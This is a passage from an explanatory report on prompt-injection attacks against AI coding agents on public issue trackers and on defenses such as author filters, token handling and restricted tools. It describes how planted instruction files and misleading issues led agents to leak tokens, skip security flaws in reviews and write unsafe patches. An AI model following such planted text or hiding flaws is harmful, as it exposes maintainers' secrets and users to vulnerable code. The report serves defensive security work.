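A filter that removes hidden text catches only the kinds it is built to detect, and Trail of Bits found one that GitHub's filter for Copilot missed. Misleading requests in visible text pass through unchanged. Filtering also disrupts projects whose agents coordinate through hidden markers, unless it exempts text from the project's own accounts. Losing the hidden notes in issue forms should matter less, since most of them tell people how to fill in the form.

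Alexopoulos and colleagues also removed visible text. After their attacks had led the review systems to approve 32 unsafe changes, they deleted the descriptions and ran the reviews again. The systems still approved 13 of the changes. The researchers then also deleted the commit messages and code comments from the 16 changes that the systems hadn't clearly rejected, and the systems rejected 12 of those. Four still passed, the same number that had originally passed with a neutral description.

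This is a strong result for review agents, but removing the description also removes explanations of honest changes whose purpose isn't obvious from the code. A project could run one review with the description and another without it, and have a person look at any disagreement. An agent that takes work from an issue can't leave out the text, because the text describes its task.

### Why rare attacks make filters hard to use

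Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one item in 3.3 million is an attack, as in the census, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 3.3 million items, it would raise about 33,000 false alarms. Because it misses 10% of attacks, that is about 37,000 false alarms for each attack caught.

| Share of items that are attacks | False alarms per attack caught |
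|---|---|
| 1 in 3.3 million | about 37,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 11 |

The filter in this example is better than the best one in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, which caught about half of the crafted reports and wrongly flagged 3% of real issues. To get down to one false alarm per attack at the census rate, a filter could wrongly flag only about one item in 3.7 million. In the census itself, almost all the items the models labeled as attacks were false alarms.

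The filter's practical value depends on who runs it. If GitHub had applied it to the 29.4 million issues and pull requests of September 2026, it would have caught eight attacks and raised about 294,000 false alarms. A single project with 1,000 new issues a year would get about ten false alarms, few enough for a maintainer to check by hand. At the average rate, that project would receive an attack about once every 3,300 years. But attackers don't choose projects at random. Nearly half the attacks in the census were on repositories belonging to six well-known companies, so a prominent project that runs an agent on every issue may be closer to the bottom row of the table.

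The true rate could be far from one in 3.3 million, since the census left out visible instructions and misleading requests and probably counted some researchers' tests. Misleading requests are especially hard to count, because reading them doesn't reveal which ones are dishonest. Someone would have to trace a vulnerability back to the issue that led to it and show that whoever filed it meant harm.

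The attack rate in the census is also based on everything people and programs had posted, including a great many items that no agent read. A project needs to know the rate among the issues its own agent reads, and nobody has measured that.

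## What limits the harm when an agent has been misled?

Some dishonest requests will get past every filter and model, so a project also has to limit the damage a misled agent could do. OpenAI treats this as the aim of good design and suggests asking which controls a person in the agent's job would have. Security engineers call the general rule least privilege, which means that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that labels issues for the date-reading library needs to read issues and change labels, but it doesn't need to edit code, publish releases or read the maintainer's other repositories.

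GitHub built its Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. By this standard, both GitLost and the Cline release were permission failures. The GitLost agent could read private repositories it didn't need, and Cline's triage workflow shared files with the workflow that published releases.

### The lethal trifecta

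Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Each is ordinary by itself, and removing any one prevents the theft. For example, an agent with no access to secrets can't leak them.

An agent that works from a public tracker has to read strangers' text. Its comments and pull requests are public, so it could reveal a secret there even if a firewall blocked every outside address. Both of these conditions are hard to remove, so the easiest of the three to remove is the agent's access to private data.

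If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Confirmation requires a user to be present, but an agent that starts on every new issue often has nobody to ask.

Removing an element of the trifecta protects much less against a bad patch. An agent can delete a security check from the date-reading library without having access to a secret or contacting anyone. The harm is in the pull request, which is what the maintainer asked for. A project can keep the patch on a separate branch and require a person to merge it, but someone still has to notice that it is unsafe.

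### Attacks in live workflows

Tests with GitInject, a system that Isbarov and colleagues built, show how much the setup around a model matters. For each run, they created a temporary public repository, installed a workflow, submitted an attack as an outsider would, and let the agent run on GitHub's real systems. They then checked what had happened in the repository and deleted it. For attacks meant to make a review miss a flaw, a model judged the result and the researchers read every verdict.

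Researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacker could open issues and pull requests and post comments, but had no rights in the project. No maintainer had to approve a run. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations that did apply, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

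| Aim of the attack | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Steal a token or key | 5 of 10 |
| Make a review overlook a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the project's bill | 4 of 4 |

The last kind of attack gives the agent a lot of text to process at the project's expense. It cost about $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

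Only one of the six combinations that used an issue succeeded, against Cline's agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. This is fairly good news for agents that read trackers, though these attacks tried to extract information and didn't ask for unsafe code.

The setup sometimes determined the outcome regardless of the model. One candidate attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers submitted it from an outside account, the workflow never started because it needed a piece of information that GitHub leaves out for outside contributions. The researchers dropped this attack from their results.

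They also checked whether three existing test suites, which simulate an agent's tools, would have predicted the live results. Of 14 attacks that worked live, the best suite predicted four and the other two predicted none. The suites' designers hadn't meant them for this, and the simulated machines lacked the credentials that a real workflow leaves within the agent's reach. A vendor that tests only in simulation could therefore miss a leak that its own standard setup makes possible.

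### Instruction files from an unmerged contribution

The most serious weakness in the GitInject tests involved instruction files. A review workflow often copies the proposed version of the project onto the machine where the agent runs. If a stranger's pull request adds or changes an instruction file, the agent's software loads that file as guidance from the project. The agent then reviews the contribution under rules that the contributor wrote and no maintainer has accepted.

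Most models treated the same request very differently depending on how it arrived. Excluding attacks meant to run up the project's bill, Isbarov and colleagues found that six of nine models resisted every attack through the text of an issue or pull request. But seven of the nine, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed both of the attacks that used instruction files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

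The wording of the attacks hardly mattered. The researchers had a model rewrite two of them in ten ways each and tried every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of the versions worked when placed in an instruction file, and none worked in a pull request description.

In one test, an instruction file told Claude, which was reviewing new code, to leave a certain kind of problem to someone else. Claude followed the instruction and didn't mention a security flaw in the code. It reported the flaw when the researchers removed the file. Better training against planted instructions doesn't fully solve this, because an instruction file is useful only if the agent follows it, and the model can't tell that a stranger wrote this one.

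A more direct solution is to keep all instruction files from unmerged contributions away from the agent. But vendors keep adding new kinds of instruction files, so a project's exclusion list soon becomes incomplete.

Outside GitHub, two instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also worked in all five runs on both GitLab, a rival platform, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On GitHub and GitLab, both attacks failed when the researchers put them in a pull request description instead. On Hugging Face, one worked in all five runs and the other in one run, possibly because that agent treats a description and an instruction file alike.

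Someone who can only file an issue cannot supply an instruction file, so this weakness mainly affects agents that review outside pull requests.

### What each defense stopped, and what it cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defenses on the nine attacks that used pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or noticing outdated documentation, to see whether the defenses interfered with normal work.

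| Defense | Attacks that still worked | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the workflow's token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent runs | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination of the three measures above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination plus an author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
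| Author filter alone | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first measure is a one-line setting that stops the standard step for copying a project's code into a workflow from also saving the token where the agent can read it. In the test, it did not prevent the agent from completing any useful tasks. The researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an AI agent.

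Restricting tools prevented every theft of tokens and keys in the test because the agent could no longer run the necessary commands, but one of the useful tasks also needed commands. The third measure, which hides Markdown changes from the reviewer, works because the instruction files in the test were written in Markdown, a simple text format. Projects also write most of their documentation in Markdown, so the measure hides legitimate changes too.

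The low-cost combination of defenses failed to stop two attacks. In one, a description persuaded the agent to overlook a flaw. The other increased the cost of running the agent. Neither attack needs a secret, a command or an instruction file. An author filter, which runs the agent only for people with a recognized role in the project, stopped both.

The filter alone did as well against these attacks as the full set of defenses, because every attack came from an outsider and the filter refuses to serve outsiders. It also let the agent complete one more useful task. The other measures are still useful against people the filter lets through. Jia Tan would have passed it by late 2022, when the account could merge changes to xz. The filter also does nothing about a harmful instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

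The samples are small. A single task accounts for the difference between four useful tasks and three, and an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%. The researchers had also selected attacks that worked, so the nine out of nine in the first row is a baseline and doesn't measure the risk to a typical project.

More importantly for public trackers, the table leaves out both attacks that used issues, because these defenses apply only to pull requests. One of those two attacks succeeded, and the researchers recommend limiting who can start the agent to prevent it. None of the attacks resembled the crafted bug reports that led agents to write unsafe code, so the table can't show how well these defenses would work against such reports.

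### Why advice can still do harm

Not letting an agent merge, the precaution in the last row of the table, prevents an unsafe change from entering the project without a human decision. But the attacks had achieved their aims before the merge stage. A token that the agent has posted in public is exposed whether or not the agent can merge, and a misleading review remains on the page for the maintainer to read.

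Suppose the date-reading library uses a review agent that can only comment. A contributor misleads it into writing that it checked a change's security and found nothing wrong. Ana still has to merge the change, but she may read the code less carefully than she would have without the review. The restriction protects the project only to the extent that Ana judges the change for herself.

If the agent needs a maintainer's approval to run, the maintainer can stop all these attacks by refusing. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval doesn't restrict the agent or sanitize the text it reads.

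### Who may start an agent, and whose text it sees

The main vendors offer many of these defenses. By default, OpenAI's Codex action, like Copilot and the Claude action, can be started only by users with write access. According to a copy of OpenAI's *Security* page for the Codex action, a project can admit other people but must list each additional bot by name. Anthropic's *Security* document describes an option to admit every bot. Its option to admit people without write access works only if the project supplies its own token, so the project can at least choose one with narrow permissions.

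Projects often copy a vendor's examples, so the examples matter as much as the warnings. Anthropic warns about letting strangers start an agent, but its published issue-triage example, which Isbarov and colleagues tested, let anyone start the agent and didn't restrict its tools. Both attacks on that workflow failed with all three Claude models, but the protection came from the models rather than the permissions.

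GitHub has also added a control for workflows, whether or not they use AI. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub (2026) introduced this as a public preview. The platform checks the list before a run starts, so no one can get around it by changing a workflow file.

Agentic Workflows has a filter that ranks content by author association. It is now on by default in public repositories and set to hide strangers' issues. According to GitHub's documentation, a maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a label the project has chosen for this. The leap-day report could then reach the agent after a person had looked at it, which is a good compromise between admitting everyone and admitting no outsiders.

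Projects can also choose to let reactions approve issues for the agent. If they do, a thumbs-up or a heart from a trusted account counts as approval by default. A maintainer might add a heart just to thank someone for a report, without considering whether an agent should act on it, so a label with a clear name is safer.

### Tokens, secrets and network access

Copilot's cloud agent can't read the secrets that a project stores for its ordinary workflows. GitHub explains that it receives only those that someone has added to the agent's own environment. Agentic Workflows hide even the AI model's credential from the agent. They keep it in a separate container, an isolated part of the machine, and a program adds it to the agent's requests to the model.

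OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises projects to run Codex without administrator rights and to make it the last step in a job, so that later steps don't inherit anything it changed. It also advises checking outside text for hidden content before Codex reads it. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code that limits which files and network addresses its commands can reach, but users have to turn it on.

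Google's Gemini workflow was more restricted than most in the GitInject tests. It didn't save the workflow's token in the copied project and allowed only a handful of commands. The researchers still obtained the Google API key, to which use of the model is billed, through an instruction file after they changed the event that starts the workflow to one that makes secrets available during outside pull requests. Google's documentation includes a security warning about using this event, and the default in its example doesn't expose the key in this way.

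In April, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that administrators could control Copilot's firewall across all of their organization's repositories and prevent individual projects from turning it off. Agentic Workflows also restrict the agent to a list of approved internet addresses.

Vendors also have to implement the controls correctly. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw that could have let an attacker gain full write access to the action's own repository by opening an issue from a bot account. Many other projects run that action, so the attacker could have harmed them too. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of it being reported.

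### Checking an agent's output before it takes effect

GitHub Agentic Workflows separate what an agent proposes from what the platform does. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the sequence:

1. The agent works with permission to read the project but not to change it.
2. It saves its proposed comments, labels or code changes in a file and stops.
3. Automatic checks remove secrets and unapproved links, and enforce limits such as a maximum number of pull requests.
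4. A second AI agent, which also can't change the project, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. If the second agent finds no threat, a separate job with narrow write permission carries out the proposals.

The limits in the third step hold even if someone has completely misled the first agent. If a project allows one comment and no code changes, the agent can't open a pull request. But permitted actions can still do harm. The GitLost leak, for example, happened through an ordinary comment that the workflow allowed. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* blames the same combination Willison describes.

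The second agent is the only step in this sequence meant to catch an unsafe patch. By default, it uses the same AI system as the first, with instructions that focus on security, which should help it catch more than a review without them. It also receives the original context, so it can compare the patch with the request. But if the issue presents the unsafe change as the fix, the patch will match the request. No published test measures how often the second agent catches such patches.

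Automatic code scanning adds another safeguard. In June 2026, GitHub extended the scans it used for Copilot to code from Claude and Codex agents on its platform (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The scans look for known kinds of vulnerabilities, exposed secrets and unsafe dependencies, and the agent tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. These scans take little effort to run and are worth having, but scanners did poorly on the patches in the study by Trad and colleagues. General scanners have particular trouble recognizing when a project-specific check is missing.

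Microsoft says Copilot's coding agent doesn't merge its own work, but not every agent on GitHub has that limit. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* lists merging a pull request as an experimental action that a project can permit. A project that wants a person to make the final decision should leave that action off and require human approval for changes to its main branch.

### What release safeguards would catch

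After a merge, an unsafe change still has to reach users through a release. Three safeguards apply at this stage.

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a package, and a user's software can check it before installing the package. Reproducible builds let anyone build the same source code and get an identical file, so a difference shows that something has changed along the way. With delayed updates, users wait, often for several days, before installing a new release, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first.

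| Safeguard | Code added only to the release package, as in part of xz | Release published with a stolen token, as with axios and Cline | Unsafe change that an agent wrote and a maintainer merged in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | Yes, if users require a package built from the public code | Usually, if users reject packages without a valid record | No, the record would be genuine |
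| Reproducible builds | Yes, if someone rebuilds from the public repository | Yes, if someone compares the package with the public code | No, every copy would contain the same flaw |
| Delayed updates | Only if someone finds the problem in time | Yes in both cases, because the projects found the problem within hours | Only if someone finds the problem in time |

The first two safeguards check that a package matches its source. They would have made the xz attack harder, but only if the comparison started from the public repository, because rebuilding xz from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Neither safeguard would have flagged the part of the backdoor in the test files.

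Build provenance and reproducible builds do not protect users from an unsafe change that an agent makes in the public source, because the released package still matches that source. Suppose Copilot removes a security check from the date-reading library at a stranger's request, and Ana merges the change. Build provenance would correctly show that the next release came from the library's own code, and a reproducible build would confirm it, but the release would still contain the flaw.

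Provenance is more useful afterward, for finding out what happened. It can connect a release to a specific version of the code, and GitHub labels each of Copilot's commits with the person who started the task and a link to the session log. GitHub also signs these commits to show that Copilot made them and nobody has altered them since. These records could help Ana trace the flaw to an issue and look for other changes based on reports from the same account, but they don't show that the request was honest.

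Waiting a week to install new releases would have protected users from the harmful versions of axios and the unauthorized version of Cline, which were available only for hours. It wouldn't have been enough for xz or event-stream, where the harmful code stayed available for weeks. A longer delay did help with xz, because distributions test new software before releasing it to most users.

Waiting to install a new release helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime, which is less likely when the change just removes a security check. A user who waits a week for every release also gets security fixes a week late and stays exposed to known flaws during that time.

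Projects can also keep agents away from the release process, which Cline didn't do. A stolen token with write access may let an attacker create or change releases, and tampered temporary files can affect a later release workflow, as OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns.

For unsafe changes made in public, tests of past security fixes are more useful than any check on the package's origin. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, half of the patches that undid a fix failed the project's tests. A project can require a test with every security fix, run all of these tests before each release, and have a person review any change to them. This would make it harder to bring back an old flaw through an ordinary-looking issue, though it would not catch a new kind of flaw.
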